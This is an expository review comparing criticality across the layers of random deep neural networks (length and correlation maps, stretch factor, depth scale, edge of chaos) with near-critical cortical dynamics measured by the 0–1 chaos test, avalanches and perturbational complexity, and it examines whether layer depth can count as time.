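# Layer depth as a stand-in for time: criticality in deep networks compared with near-critical brain dynamics

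## How a signal changes from layer to layer in a random deep network

Criticality is the condition of a physical system at the boundary between two phases. A magnet is critical at the temperature where it loses its magnetisation, and near that temperature a small disturbance spreads further and fades more slowly than at other temperatures. Physicists who study deep learning apply the term to artificial neural networks, in which a signal passes through a series of layers. They find a boundary between networks that make similar inputs more alike and networks that make them less alike. Neuroscientists apply the term to the cortex, based on recordings that last seconds or minutes. The mathematics is simpler for artificial networks.

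### Units, weights and layers

An artificial neuron, or unit, takes in several numbers and puts out one. *Neural network models and deep learning* (Kriegeskorte and Golan, 2019), a primer for biologists, describes the usual kind. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, which represents the strength of that connection, then adds up the products and a constant of its own, the bias. The result is the preactivation, which a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, turns into the unit's output. Most of the theory below uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that nearly equals its input near zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

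In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and each layer receives input only from earlier layers. The network is deep if it has more than one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output). The network's width is the number of units in a layer, and a layer's depth is its position counted from the input. A forward pass computes the output from one input, evaluating each layer once.

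In a recurrent network the connections form cycles, so the activity of a set of units at one moment affects the activity of the same units at the next. Kriegeskorte and Golan show how to unfold such a network by copying its units once for every time step and connecting each copy to the next. This gives a feedforward network with one layer per time step. Its weights are tied, meaning that they are the same between every pair of neighbouring layers. An ordinary feedforward network has untied weights, a separate set for each layer. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on recurrence in vision, explains that dropping the requirement for the unfolded layers to share their weights gives a deep feedforward network that contains the recurrent one as a special case.

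### One input: the length map

Before training, a network's weights are random. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how a deep network in this state changes the signals that pass through it. They drew every weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the width of the layer that sends the signal. They drew the biases in the same way, with variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps a unit's total input the same size however wide the layer is. The weights are untied, meaning that every layer has its own random matrix. For a given activation function φ, σ_w and σ_b together describe a family of networks.

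The first quantity to follow is the size of a single signal. Poole and colleagues measure it by q(l), the mean of the squared preactivations over the units of layer l. Consider one unit in layer l+1. Its preactivation is a sum of N products, each a random weight times an output from layer l, plus a bias. Because the weights are independent and have mean zero, the cross terms cancel on average. The expected square of the sum is therefore σ_w² times the mean squared output of layer l, plus σ_b². In a wide layer the preactivations themselves follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance q(l), so an average over a standard Gaussian variable z can replace the average over units:

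q(l+1) = σ_w² · E[ φ(√q(l) · z)² ] + σ_b²

Here E means the average over z. This is the length map. It contains no individual weights because, in a wide layer, a sum over many independent random terms varies little from one draw of the weights to another. A single wide network therefore behaves almost exactly like the average over all networks in its family, a property physicists call self-averaging. The remaining fluctuations are of relative order 1/√N, which is about 3% for a layer of 1,000 units and about 12% for a layer of 64.

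Applying the map repeatedly gives the length that a signal settles to. With any nonzero bias variance, a tanh network has one stable length q∗ above zero, because the biases add new input at every layer. Without biases, every signal shrinks towards zero if σ_w is below 1. If σ_w is above 1, small signals grow and large ones shrink until both reach the same nonzero length. In simulated tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer, Poole and colleagues found that signal lengths closely matched the map's predictions and often settled within 4 layers.

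### Two inputs: the correlation map and the stretch factor

A network that gave every signal the same length could still be useful, provided that it kept different inputs apart. Poole and colleagues therefore sent two inputs through the same network and followed the correlation coefficient c(l) between their preactivations. It equals 1 when the two signals point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Since the lengths settle so quickly, one can set both to q∗, and the same argument as before gives the correlation map:

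c(l+1) = ( σ_w² · E[ φ(u₁) φ(u₂) ] + σ_b² ) / q∗

The variables u₁ and u₂ are Gaussian with variance q∗ and correlation c(l). The value c = 1 is always a fixed point, since two identical signals stay identical. The fate of two slightly different signals depends on the slope of the map at that point:

χ₁ = σ_w² · E[ φ′(√q∗ · z)² ]

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The formula also has a direct reading. Change the preactivations of one layer by a small random amount. Each unit passes its share of the change on, multiplied by the local slope φ′, and the random weights of the next layer mix these shares. On average the squared size of the change grows by σ_w² times the mean squared slope, which is χ₁. Poole and colleagues accordingly call χ₁ a multiplicative stretch factor. Larger weights raise it directly. They also produce larger signals, which push tanh units into the flat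 parts of the curve, where the slope is small, and this partly offsets the increase.

In a very wide network, a small squared distance D₀ between two signals becomes χ₁ˡ · D₀ after l layers. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the distance shrinks and c = 1 is a stable end point. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where nearby signals separate and c = 1 is unstable. The edge of chaos is the line χ₁ = 1 in the plane of σ_w and σ_b. For tanh units with σ_b = 0.3, it lies at σ_w ≈ 1.396, according to *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023).

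In the chaotic phase just above the transition, the correlation between two inputs settles at a value between 0 and 1. At this value, the shared biases, which make signals alike, balance the weights and nonlinearities, which make them differ. Only much larger weights drive the correlation to zero. Poole and colleagues found that correlations typically take about 20 layers to approach their final value, while lengths take 4, because each layer changes the correlation by a smaller proportion.

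They wanted to know what chaos allows a network to compute, so they sent a circle of inputs through random networks and measured its image in each layer. In the chaotic phase, the curve grew exponentially longer with depth and stayed as sharply bent as before, so it became a tangle. A network with a single hidden layer cannot produce this growth because, for the circle, the length per unit can increase at most as the square root of the width.

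### The depth scale

How far does information about the input travel before it is lost? Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, answered this with two lengths, both counted in layers. One describes how quickly the size of a signal settles, and it stays short everywhere. The other, ξ_c, describes how quickly the correlation between two signals approaches its final value. In the ordered phase the remaining difference shrinks by the factor χ₁ at each layer. Writing χ₁ˡ as e^(−l/ξ_c) gives

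ξ_c = −1 / ln χ₁

so ξ_c is the number of layers over which the difference falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. As χ₁ approaches 1 its logarithm approaches 0, and the depth scale grows without limit. In the chaotic phase the formula changes, because the correlation settles at a value below 1 and the slope of the map at that value sets the rate. This second expression also diverges at the boundary. Physicists recognise the pattern from continuous phase transitions, where the correlation length of a material diverges at the critical point, and Bukva, de Gier and colleagues (2023), in *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, use exactly that name for the depth scale in the ordered phase.

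On the edge of chaos, where the depth scale is infinite, the network preserves only infinitesimal differences. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) reports that differences of ordinary size decay in proportion to 1/l at large depth, with a constant that depends on the curvature of the activation function. This change from exponential to power-law decay is another familiar sign of a critical point. Some architectures come close to this behaviour without fine tuning. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to a running state instead of replacing it. *Mean Field Residual Networks* (Yang and Schoenholz, 2017) showed that with tanh units the correlation then approaches its limit at a polynomial rate, so the network stays near the boundary for many layers.

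The depth scale ξ_c helps predict how deep a network can be and still be trained. Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how the error at the output depends on each weight. The learning algorithm computes them backwards from the last layer to the first. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the squared gradient also changes by the factor χ₁ at each layer, so it vanishes in the ordered phase and explodes in the chaotic phase. They confirmed both effects in random networks of 240 layers. They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify small images, with weight variances from 1 to 4. Training succeeded up to a depth of about 6ξ_c, whichever data set or training method they used. The theory predicts that the maximum depth is proportional to ξ_c, but Schoenholz and colleagues did not explain the factor of six.

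Bukva and colleagues trained 100-layer networks at many points along the edge of chaos and found that accuracy fell where the signals were large enough to saturate the tanh units. On their evidence, being on the edge is necessary but not sufficient for the best training of such deep networks. The critical point is also easily lost. Dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training, makes two copies of the same input differ, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point and the divergence disappears. When Schoenholz and colleagues switched off only 1% of the units, the greatest trainable depth fell to about 100 layers.

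### A worked example

In a tanh network without biases, every signal shrinks to zero when σ_w is below 1, so q∗ = 0. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the stretch factor is χ₁ = σ_w². After 20 layers, the squared size of a small perturbation has therefore been multiplied by σ_w⁴⁰.

| σ_w | χ₁ | Depth scale (layers) | Squared perturbation left after 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 4.7 | 1.5% |
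| 0.95 | 0.903 | 9.7 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 50 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 500 | 96% |

Raising σ_w by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the depth scale ten times longer. A 20-layer network removes nearly all of the perturbation at σ_w = 0.9 but passes most of it on at 0.99.

The percentages refer to the squared distance between two signals, not to their correlation. Without biases, both signals shrink to zero, so the distance between them disappears even though their directions can stay distinct. The example also stops at σ_w = 1. Above that value, the signals keep a nonzero length, the tanh units begin to saturate, and χ₁ falls below σ_w². Close to the transition to chaos, Caesar's approximation is ln χ₁ ≈ (σ_w² − 1)²/3. At σ_w = 1.1, this gives growth of only about 1.5% per layer, although σ_w² is 1.21.

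The table also assumes very wide layers. In a narrow network the stretch varies from layer to layer, and this variation does not average out. A layer that increases the squared distance by 10% and another that reduces it by 10% together leave 99% of it. Caesar treats the logarithm of the distance as a random walk, to which this effect adds a small downward drift proportional to 1/N. For σ_w = 0.99 and a width of 64, the drift lowers the typical squared distance after 20 layers from 67% of its initial value to about 49%. It also moves the edge of chaos for a typical network to larger weights. Without biases, the critical value of σ_w² at width 64 is 1.31 instead of 1.

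### Where the language of time comes in

The variable l in these equations counts layers, and each layer is calculated from the one before it. Poole and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as if it changed in time. They call the forward pass "feedforward dynamics" and write that in the ordered phase "nearby points become more similar over time", although the similarity grows over layers. This wording goes back to the source of part of their method, dynamical mean field theory, which they took from 1988 work by Haim Sompolinsky and colleagues on chaos in random networks. The neurons in those networks are recurrent, and their activity does run in time. In the deep network, the layer number replaces the time step in the equations, so depth can be called a pseudo-time.

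Tamai and colleagues explicitly treat network depth as "a temporal degree of freedom". They compare the ordered state to an absorbing state, which a system can enter but not leave, because two signals that coincide in one layer coincide in all later ones. They also compute a Lyapunov exponent over layers, which they call "a slight abuse of language". A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two nearby states of a system separate. For very wide networks, it equals half of ln χ₁, because χ₁ refers to squared distances. The exponent is zero at the edge of chaos, as it is at the onset of chaos in a system that runs in time.

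A Lyapunov exponent is defined as a limit over an infinitely long run. Tamai and colleagues approached that limit by following signals through 100,000 layers, far more than any network in practical use has. Poole and colleagues found that nearby signals separate as they pass through a feedforward network, but this separation can continue only until the last layer, so their title calls it "transient chaos".

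Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, applies the same reading to language models. The layers of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, are one of three "clocks", alongside the steps of training and the sequence of generated words or word fragments. Farid notes that the analogy is limited because every block of layers has its own weights, so the rule of change varies from step to step, and because the run lasts only between 6 and about 100 steps. Long-run quantities such as the Lyapunov exponent therefore need finite-time versions. The short run also restricts the use of depth as pseudo-time, since near the edge of chaos the depth scale can easily exceed the number of layers, and the network then ends before the slow decay that marks a critical system is complete.

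The mathematics of a phase transition over depth is sound, and experiments support it. But the depth scale describes what happens to a single input as it passes through successive layers, while the cortical findings concern activity that continues for seconds or minutes in one set of neurons. It is therefore unclear whether criticality over depth can count as the kind of criticality studied in the cortex.

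## Near-critical activity in the conscious cortex: what is measured and over what time

Neuroscientists who describe the waking cortex as near-critical can mean that it is near either of two boundaries. The first depends on how many further events each event, such as the firing of a group of neurons, triggers on average. If the number is below one, activity soon dies out and the cortex is subcritical. If it is above one, activity spreads through the whole network and the cortex is supercritical. At exactly one, the cascades of activity, called avalanches, come in all sizes and durations. The second boundary is the edge of chaos, where the largest Lyapunov exponent is zero. It is defined as in random deep networks, except that nearby states separate over seconds instead of layers.

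Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022), in *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*, argue that the conscious cortex operates near the edge of chaos. Earlier work had relied mostly on avalanches, whose power-law statistics appear at many kinds of phase transition and so cannot show which transition the cortex is near. Toker and colleagues also list deep neural networks among the systems that process information best at the edge of chaos, so the comparison with layered networks already appears in the neuroscience literature.

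### A cortex model with a known Lyapunov exponent

Showing directly that a brain is chaotic would require running it twice from almost the same state and watching the two runs separate, which is possible only in a simulation. Toker and colleagues therefore began with a mean-field model, developed by Steyn-Ross, Steyn-Ross and Sleigh, which describes the average activity of large populations of neurons. It simulates the slow electrical waves of the cortex, below about 4 Hz. In the model's waking setting, excitation balances inhibition, and the inhibitory cells have strong direct electrical contacts with one another. Anaesthesia strengthens the inhibition and slightly weakens these contacts. Weakening the contacts much more produces a seizure.

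Each simulation covered 10 seconds. Toker and colleagues switched off the model's random inputs and estimated the largest Lyapunov exponent from how quickly similar runs diverged. The exponent was slightly positive for waking and more strongly positive for anaesthesia, so both were chaotic. It was negative for seizures, which means the activity was periodic and small disturbances faded.

They then switched the random inputs back on and measured how much information the activity contained, using Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts the distinct patterns needed to describe a sequence. A repetitive sequence compresses well and so scores low. To apply the measure, they first converted the signal to a string of ones and zeros, according to whether its momentary amplitude was above or below average. Toker and colleagues calculated the complexity in three ways: for each channel separately (univariate),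 for all channels jointly, and for one long string that combined the channels time point by time point (concatenated). They divided each result by the complexity of a scrambled signal with the same frequencies, so that a slowing of the waves alone would not count as a loss of information.

They compared the three brain states with 773 other settings of the model. Complexity was highest when the exponent was near zero and lower on either side, and the waking setting was close to the peak.

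### The 0–1 test for chaos

A real recording provides only one run, so Toker and colleagues used the 0–1 test, which needs a single time series and no equations. *On the Implementation of the 0–1 Test for Chaos* (Gottwald and Melbourne, 2009) explains how to carry it out. The test produces a number K, which is close to 0 for regular motion and close to 1 for chaos.

The test uses the data to steer a walk in a plane. At every time step the walker turns by a fixed angle c and takes a step whose length is the current data value, φ. If the data are constant, the walker goes round in a circle. Other regular series also keep the path within bounds for nearly every choice of c. Chaotic data make the walker drift away at random, like a particle in Brownian motion. The calculation has four steps:

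1. Choose an angle c at random and compute the walker's position after n data points, p(n) = Σ φ(j) cos(jc) and q(n) = Σ φ(j) sin(jc), where j runs from 1 to n.
2. Compute the mean square displacement, which is the average squared distance between positions n steps apart. For a series of N points, n runs up to N/10.
3. Subtract an oscillating term that comes only from the mean of the data. Then compute the correlation coefficient between the remaining displacement and n. It approaches 1 if the displacement grows in proportion to n, as in Brownian motion, and 0 if the displacement stays bounded.
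4. Repeat this for about 100 angles and take the median as K. The median removes the influence of angles that happen to match a frequency in the data, for which even a regular signal carries the walker steadily away.

The theory behind the test assumes a deterministic system, in which one fixed rule produces each state from the one before. The series must also be long enough to sample the states the system typically visits. Close to the edge of chaos it must be longer still, because correlations fade slowly there. Gottwald and Melbourne show this with the logistic map, a simple equation that becomes chaotic when a parameter passes a threshold. Just above the threshold, where the map was already chaotic, 2,000 data points gave K = 0.027. Only the way K changed as the series got longer distinguished this chaos from regular motion. Sampling too often also distorts the result. For the Lorenz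 system, a standard example of chaos, 100,000 closely spaced points gave a K near 0.

### From the model to recordings

Because the model describes only slow waves, Toker and colleagues removed faster activity from the recordings. For each channel, they used an algorithm to find the slowest genuine oscillation between 1 and 6 Hz, then filtered out activity above that frequency. The cutoff averaged 3.27 Hz. They left out channels without such an oscillation. To avoid sampling too finely, they kept only the peaks and troughs of the filtered wave and applied a modified 0–1 test to those.

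They first tested this procedure on the model with its random inputs on. K correlated with the true Lyapunov exponent at r = 0.84, accounting for about 70% of the variation in the exponent. This check matters because the series were so short. A wave with nothing above 3.27 Hz has at most about 65 peaks and troughs in 10 seconds, the length of the simulations and of the windows into which Toker and colleagues divided the patients' recordings. Gottwald and Melbourne used thousands of points. With only 65, K cannot prove that a signal is chaotic, but the model results support using it as an index that rises with the exponent.

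The recordings covered several states:

- **Waking, anaesthesia and seizures:** Electrodes on the surface of the cortex recorded two macaques and five epilepsy patients while awake. They also recorded both macaques and three patients under anaesthesia with propofol, in some cases combined with sevoflurane, and two patients during generalised seizures. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head, captured a seizure in one more patient.
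- **LSD:** Sixteen volunteers had MEG recordings after LSD and after a placebo.
- **Recovery of consciousness:** Four patients with traumatic brain injury had electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, as they regained consciousness.

Compared with waking, K rose under anaesthesia and fell during seizures, and Lempel–Ziv complexity fell in both. Under LSD, K fell slightly while complexity rose. Larger falls in K were associated with higher ratings of the experience's intensity (partial correlation 0.55). Toker and colleagues conclude that waking activity lies slightly on the chaotic side of the edge, that anaesthesia pushes it deeper into chaos, and that seizures make it periodic. The LSD result is their main evidence that waking activity is on the chaotic side. If complexity peaks at the edge, a drug that raises complexity while reducing chaos must be moving the cortex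 towards the edge from that side.

They checked the peak with a test that fits one line to the data at low K and another to the data at high K. An inverted U requires a significant rise followed by a significant fall. In the recordings, univariate and concatenated complexity met this requirement. Joint complexity fell significantly at high K, but its rise at low K was not significant (P = 0.137).

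For possible clinical use, Toker and colleagues also converted K into a score for closeness to the edge. The score equals 1 at a chosen value of K and declines to 0 as K approaches either 0 or 1. They tried 19 values for the peak on recordings from 12 subjects, including the two macaques, in both conscious and unconscious states. After correction for multiple tests, the score distinguished the two states only with the peak at 0.85, so they chose and tested this value on the same subjects. With this peak, the score rose in all four brain-injured patients as they recovered, whereas K itself was higher during unconsciousness in three of them and lower in the fourth.

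The samples were small, and some of the brain-injured patients received painkillers or anaesthetics on the day of a recording. Toker and colleagues did not know exactly when the drugs were given, so the drugs may explain part of the difference. They also found that K varied more near the edge and depended on how they prepared the signal. They accept that waking activity could lie on the periodic side.

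Even the direction of the change under anaesthesia is disputed. Solovey and colleagues had earlier reported that propofol makes activity in the macaque cortex more stable, and half of their data sets came from the same recordings. Toker and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the definition of stability. Solovey and colleagues fitted a linear model, in which activity is stable if it does not grow without limit, whereas the 0–1 test is meant to detect sensitivity to small disturbances.

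Toker, Müller and colleagues (2024) found partial support in a follow-up, *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states*. They recorded from the cortex and the thalamus, a deeper structure that relays signals to the cortex and between cortical regions. They used a wider band, from 1 to 13 Hz, and a new model in which K correlated with the estimated exponent at 0.76. Propofol raised K in rats (p = 0.002), but the rise in human patients was not significant (p = 0.065). K fell during seizures in rats and under a psychedelic drug in mice. Information transfer from slow waves in one region to fast waves in the other was greatest at intermediate values of K.

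### The response to a magnetic pulse

The perturbational complexity index is a measure of consciousness based on the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse from a coil outside the head, so it does not depend on a long stretch of spontaneous activity. EEG electrodes record how the response spreads, and the index is the normalised Lempel–Ziv complexity of its pattern in space and time. A high score requires a response that is both widespread and varied. A response scores low if it stays local and fades quickly, or if it spreads widely but looks much the same everywhere.

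The response to one pulse lasts a fraction of a second, but researchers average the responses to many pulses. *Criticality of resting-state EEG predicts perturbational complexity and level of consciousness* (Maschke, O'Byrne and colleagues, 2023) uses data from sessions of 6 to 8 minutes, with up to 250 pulses at one site. The index therefore describes a brief event, but estimating it requires the cortex to respond similarly for several minutes.

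Maschke and colleagues asked whether resting activity before the pulses could predict the index. They had data from 15 healthy adults, five each under propofol, xenon and ketamine. All 15 became unresponsive, but those on ketamine later reported vivid dreams, so the researchers could separate loss of consciousness from loss of responsiveness. Each recording contained 1.5 to 5 minutes of clean resting EEG.

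An event was the peak of any excursion of more than two standard deviations from a channel's mean. Events that followed one another within 8 milliseconds, on any channel, belonged to the same avalanche, and the avalanche's size was the number of electrodes involved. Propofol and xenon made avalanches rarer and smaller, and lowered the branching ratio, the average number of events that each event triggers. Under ketamine, avalanches became shorter, but their number and the branching ratio did not change significantly.

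Maschke and colleagues measured chaos in 10-second windows using the 0–1 test and a direct estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent. Both measures increased under propofol and xenon but not under ketamine. The 0–1 test's output, K, depended on the filter cutoff. Propofol raised K at cutoffs from 1 to 4 Hz and xenon at cutoffs from 4 to 7 Hz, so both drugs raised it only at 4 Hz.

The unconscious cortex was thus subcritical in how activity spread, but also further into chaos. Loss of consciousness can have both effects at once because the cortex has at least two boundaries, one for the spread of activity and one between order and chaos. In a random deep network, the stretch factor χ₁ alone determines whether the network is ordered or chaotic.

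Maschke and colleagues then combined their resting measures to predict each person's perturbational complexity index, using a model fitted to the other 14 people. The average error was 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.35 perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states, for both the measured and the predicted index. Some of this accuracy probably comes from the large gap between the two kinds of state, since a model that only told them apart would already make fairly small errors. The delay between the resting recording and the end of the pulses also adds uncertainty.

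Other work also connects resting activity with the response to a pulse. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*, found that spontaneous EEG becomes less complex under propofol. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (2025) describes a large-scale brain model in which a similar dynamical regime produces both varied spontaneous activity and complex responses. Several minutes of spontaneous activity and a response of less than a second may therefore reflect the same property of the cortex.

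### The ConCrit hypothesis

In *The ConCrit framework*, Algom and Shriki (2026) propose critical brain dynamics as a mechanism that could unify the leading theories of consciousness. In their view, a system capable of conscious experience is more likely to be conscious near a critical point and tends to lose consciousness as it moves away. They argue that near criticality, internal representations become richer and the system becomes more sensitive to its own state.

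Algom, Nachshoni and colleagues (2026), in *From structure to experience*, distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. In the weak version, closeness to criticality makes conscious experience more likely or more intense. In the strong version, criticality is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, so every significant change in conscious state must come with a measurable shift relative to the critical point. They limit the framework to biological systems in which researchers can assess consciousness independently, through behaviour and clinical signs, and allow that there may be other routes to consciousness.

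Varley, Sporns and colleagues (2020), in *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics*, point out that researchers have found signs of criticality in cultured neurons and in turtle brains removed from the animal. They conclude that criticality is not sufficient for consciousness. Restricting the strong version of the hypothesis to systems capable of experience excludes these cases, but it also leaves the hypothesis with no prediction for any system whose capacity for experience is in doubt, including artificial networks.

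### Doubts about the evidence

Most criticism concerns avalanches. One paper had reported the same signs of criticality in cultures, brain slices, and anaesthetised and awake animals. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, Destexhe and Touboul (2021) applied that paper's tests to simulated firing from two non-critical systems, and both systems passed. They also asked how criticality could matter for information processing if it looks the same in such different states.

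The power laws are also uncertain. *Avalanche Analysis from Multielectrode Ensemble Recordings* (2012) compares waking and sleep in cats, monkeys and humans. Avalanche sizes never clearly followed a power law when measured from the firing of single neurons. They appeared to follow one in local field potentials, which reflect the combined activity of many cells, but stricter statistical tests did not confirm it.

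The same critics also argued that a well-known model of cortical networks shows no peak in information near its phase transition, where the criticality hypothesis predicts one. Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, found such a peak, as long as random inputs did not drive the network too strongly.

A common answer to the problem of false power laws is to require more than a power law. Suppose that the number of avalanches falls with size as a power law with exponent τ and with duration as one with exponent α, and that the average size grows with duration as a power law with exponent δ. At criticality the three exponents should satisfy

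δ = (α − 1) / (τ − 1)

*Theoretical foundations of studying criticality in the brain* (2022) calls the exponents meaningless as evidence unless they satisfy this relation, because many non-critical processes also produce power laws. *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity* (2022) more cautiously calls it perhaps a stronger test. The results on consciousness are mixed. Maschke and colleagues found that propofol and xenon increased the deviation from the relation, while ketamine did not. In 10-minute recordings from one macaque, Varley and colleagues found that propofol greatly reduced the size and duration of avalanches, but some agreement with the relation remained in every state.

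*Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition* (2022) looks for a phase transition as the propofol dose rises, rather than relying on power laws. If the waking brain is close to such a transition, increasing doses should push it across.

The 0–1 test does not use avalanches, so these objections do not apply to it directly. Its weaknesses are that the time series are short and the results depend on how the signal is filtered. Together, the studies support the claim that several measures change when people lose consciousness more strongly than they support the claim that the waking cortex sits at a particular critical point.

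The table lists what each measure requires. To take these measures over layers, one would need equivalents for the conditions in the last column.

| Measure | What researchers record | How long | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche statistics | Large deflections on many electrodes | 1.5 to 5 minutes in Maschke and colleagues; 10 minutes in Varley and colleagues | The electrodes, the threshold and the general state of the brain |
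| Largest Lyapunov exponent in a model | Simulated runs that start from nearly the same state | 10 seconds of simulated time | The equations and their parameters |
| K from the 0–1 test | Peaks and troughs of a slow wave on one channel | Windows of 10 seconds | The rule that produces each state from the last, and the quantity recorded |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | A signal converted to zeros and ones | Windows of 10 seconds in Maschke and colleagues | The method of conversion and the sampling rate |
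| Perturbational complexity index | The EEG response to a magnetic pulse | A fraction of a second per response; 6 to 8 minutes for up to 250 pulses | The site of the pulse and the way the cortex responds |

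## The view that layers are time steps

Mathematically, a dynamical system needs a state and a rule that turns each state into the next, but its steps don't have to be moments in time. On this view, a signal passing through the layers of a network is a dynamical process just as a swinging pendulum or a spreading epidemic is, and criticality over depth is criticality in the usual sense.

### The formal argument

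Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, sets out the argument term by term. Kent wanted to explain why tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and began with a textbook definition. A dynamical system has three parts:

- a set T of times that add together
- a set X of possible states
- an evolution function Φ, which takes an interval of time and a state and gives the state after that interval

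The evolution function must be consistent, so that advancing by a and then by b gives the same result as advancing by a + b:

Φ(b, Φ(a, x)) = Φ(a + b, x)

For a network with L layers, Kent replaces the times with the layer numbers from 0 to L, and the states with the possible patterns of activity in a layer. The evolution function becomes the calculation that leads from one layer to the next:

z(l+1) = φ(W_l · z(l) + b_l)

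Here z(l) is the activity of layer l, W_l and b_l are the weights and biases that map it to the next layer, and φ is the activation function. Passing through two layers and then three more gives the same result as passing through five.

The weights in this formula carry a layer number, so the state alone does not determine what comes next. One must also know which layer the signal has reached. Mathematicians call a system autonomous if its rule stays the same and non-autonomous if the rule depends on the time. A pendulum of fixed length is autonomous. If someone slowly pulls in the string, the same position and speed lead to different motion at different times, and the pendulum is non-autonomous. The evolution function then needs a starting time and a finishing time, and the condition becomes

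Φ(t, s) ∘ Φ(s, r) = Φ(t, r), for r ≤ s ≤ t

which means that going from r to s and then from s to t is the same as going from r to t. A feedforward network meets this condition exactly. Alternatively, one can make the layer number part of the state. A single fixed rule then covers the whole network: look up the weights for this layer, apply them, and raise the number by one.

Applied mathematicians routinely use such descriptions. *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models* (2025) describes the layer-by-layer formula, with separate parameters for each layer, as "well known". *Vanilla Feedforward Neural Networks as a Discretization of Dynamical Systems* (2022) relates plain networks of constant width to differential equations whose rule of change depends on time.

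Layers are even more like time steps in residual networks, where the layer-by-layer additions resemble the many short steps a computer uses to approximate continuous motion. *Deep Neural Networks as Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes how this resemblance led to neural ordinary differential equations, in which depth is continuous and the software that solves the equation can adjust its step size. Layers are then only the points where the solver recalculates the rate of change.

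Kent also measured how small changes grow in ResNet18, a trained residual network with 18 layers. A change chosen to affect the output as much as possible grew about 747-fold between input and output, an average exponent of 0.368 per layer. The average growth factor was 847 for ResNet152, which has 152 layers, compared with 781 for ResNet18. With the same exponent as ResNet18, ResNet152 would have multiplied such a change by more than 10²⁴. The deeper network therefore has a smaller exponent, which makes it a different process rather than a longer run of the same one.

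The definition is also easy to satisfy, since any calculation done in stages meets it, including a tax form completed line by line. The argument is stronger if networks also follow the laws physicists have found in systems that change over time.

### Branching and chaos between input and output

Simon Vock and Christian Meisel, who work in neurology at the Charité hospital in Berlin, apply measures from brain research to deep networks. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, write the network as

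S(t+1) = g(S(t) · W(t))

where S(t) is the activity of all the units in layer t, W(t) is the matrix of weights leading to the next layer, and g is a rescaled tanh. The letter that counts layers is simply t. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, keep the equation and say outright that moving from one layer to the next corresponds to "successive steps of the dynamics".

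They use two measures of closeness to criticality. One is a branching parameter σ, the average activity of the output layer divided by that of the input layer. Its critical value is 1, like that of the branching ratio in the cortex, but the cortical ratio covers a single step, while σ covers all the layers. In a network with nine hidden layers (ten sets of weights), a σ of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of about 0.93 per layer.

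The other measure is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

λ₀ = (1/L) · ln Λ₀

where Λ₀ is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a tiny change to the input. It describes the most sensitive direction, whereas χ₁ is an average over directions. In a short random network, λ₀ can therefore be above zero even when χ₁ equals 1.

The 2025 paper defines a layer's activity as the average absolute output of its units. The 2026 paper instead defines a unit's activity as the standard deviation of its output across a batch of inputs (32 images in the main experiment), so a unit that gives the same output for every image has zero activity, however large that output is. This second definition shows how well a unit distinguishes inputs, but it has no meaning for a single forward pass. It compares separate passes that do not affect one another, whereas the fluctuations in an EEG recording belong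 to one continuing process.

To locate the transition, Vock and Meisel built random networks of 1,000 layers with 25 to 1,600 units each. Signals died out within a few layers when the weights were small and grew when the weights were large. Between these regimes, λ₀ passed through zero and the network gave distinguishable responses to the widest range of input strengths. The critical weight strength was lower in wider networks. Much of this shift arises because they drew the weights from a range that did not depend on the width N, without the division by N that Poole and colleagues use. This alone would make the critical strength fall as N^(−0.5), and their fitted exponent is −0.545. Vock and Meisel present the shift as a finite-size effect like those in physics.

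The 2026 paper tests whether a network can reach the critical point without outside tuning, as models of the cortex can. Each unit has an activity threshold, set to the average activity of the input. Units below the threshold strengthen some of their incoming connections, and units above it weaken some. Networks that began far on either side of the transition all ended with σ near 1 and λ₀ near 0. The rule almost guarantees the result for σ, because it pushes every layer towards the activity level of the input. The result for λ₀ is more informative, because the rule never uses λ₀.

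Among 80 image-recognition models, those closer to criticality were more accurate, and penalizing departures from criticality during training raised accuracy. The local rule in the 2026 paper also kept networks near criticality, but it made them less accurate. The 2025 paper concludes that criticality is a "substrate-independent principle of intelligence", meaning it applies whether a network consists of neurons or of software. The evidence from networks supports a narrower claim, that image classifiers tend to work better when signals neither fade nor grow too much. In their methods, Vock and Meisel themselves describe the Lyapunov exponent more cautiously, as part of "an analogy between DNNs [deep neural networks] and dynamical systems".

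### Depth as the time axis of a phase transition

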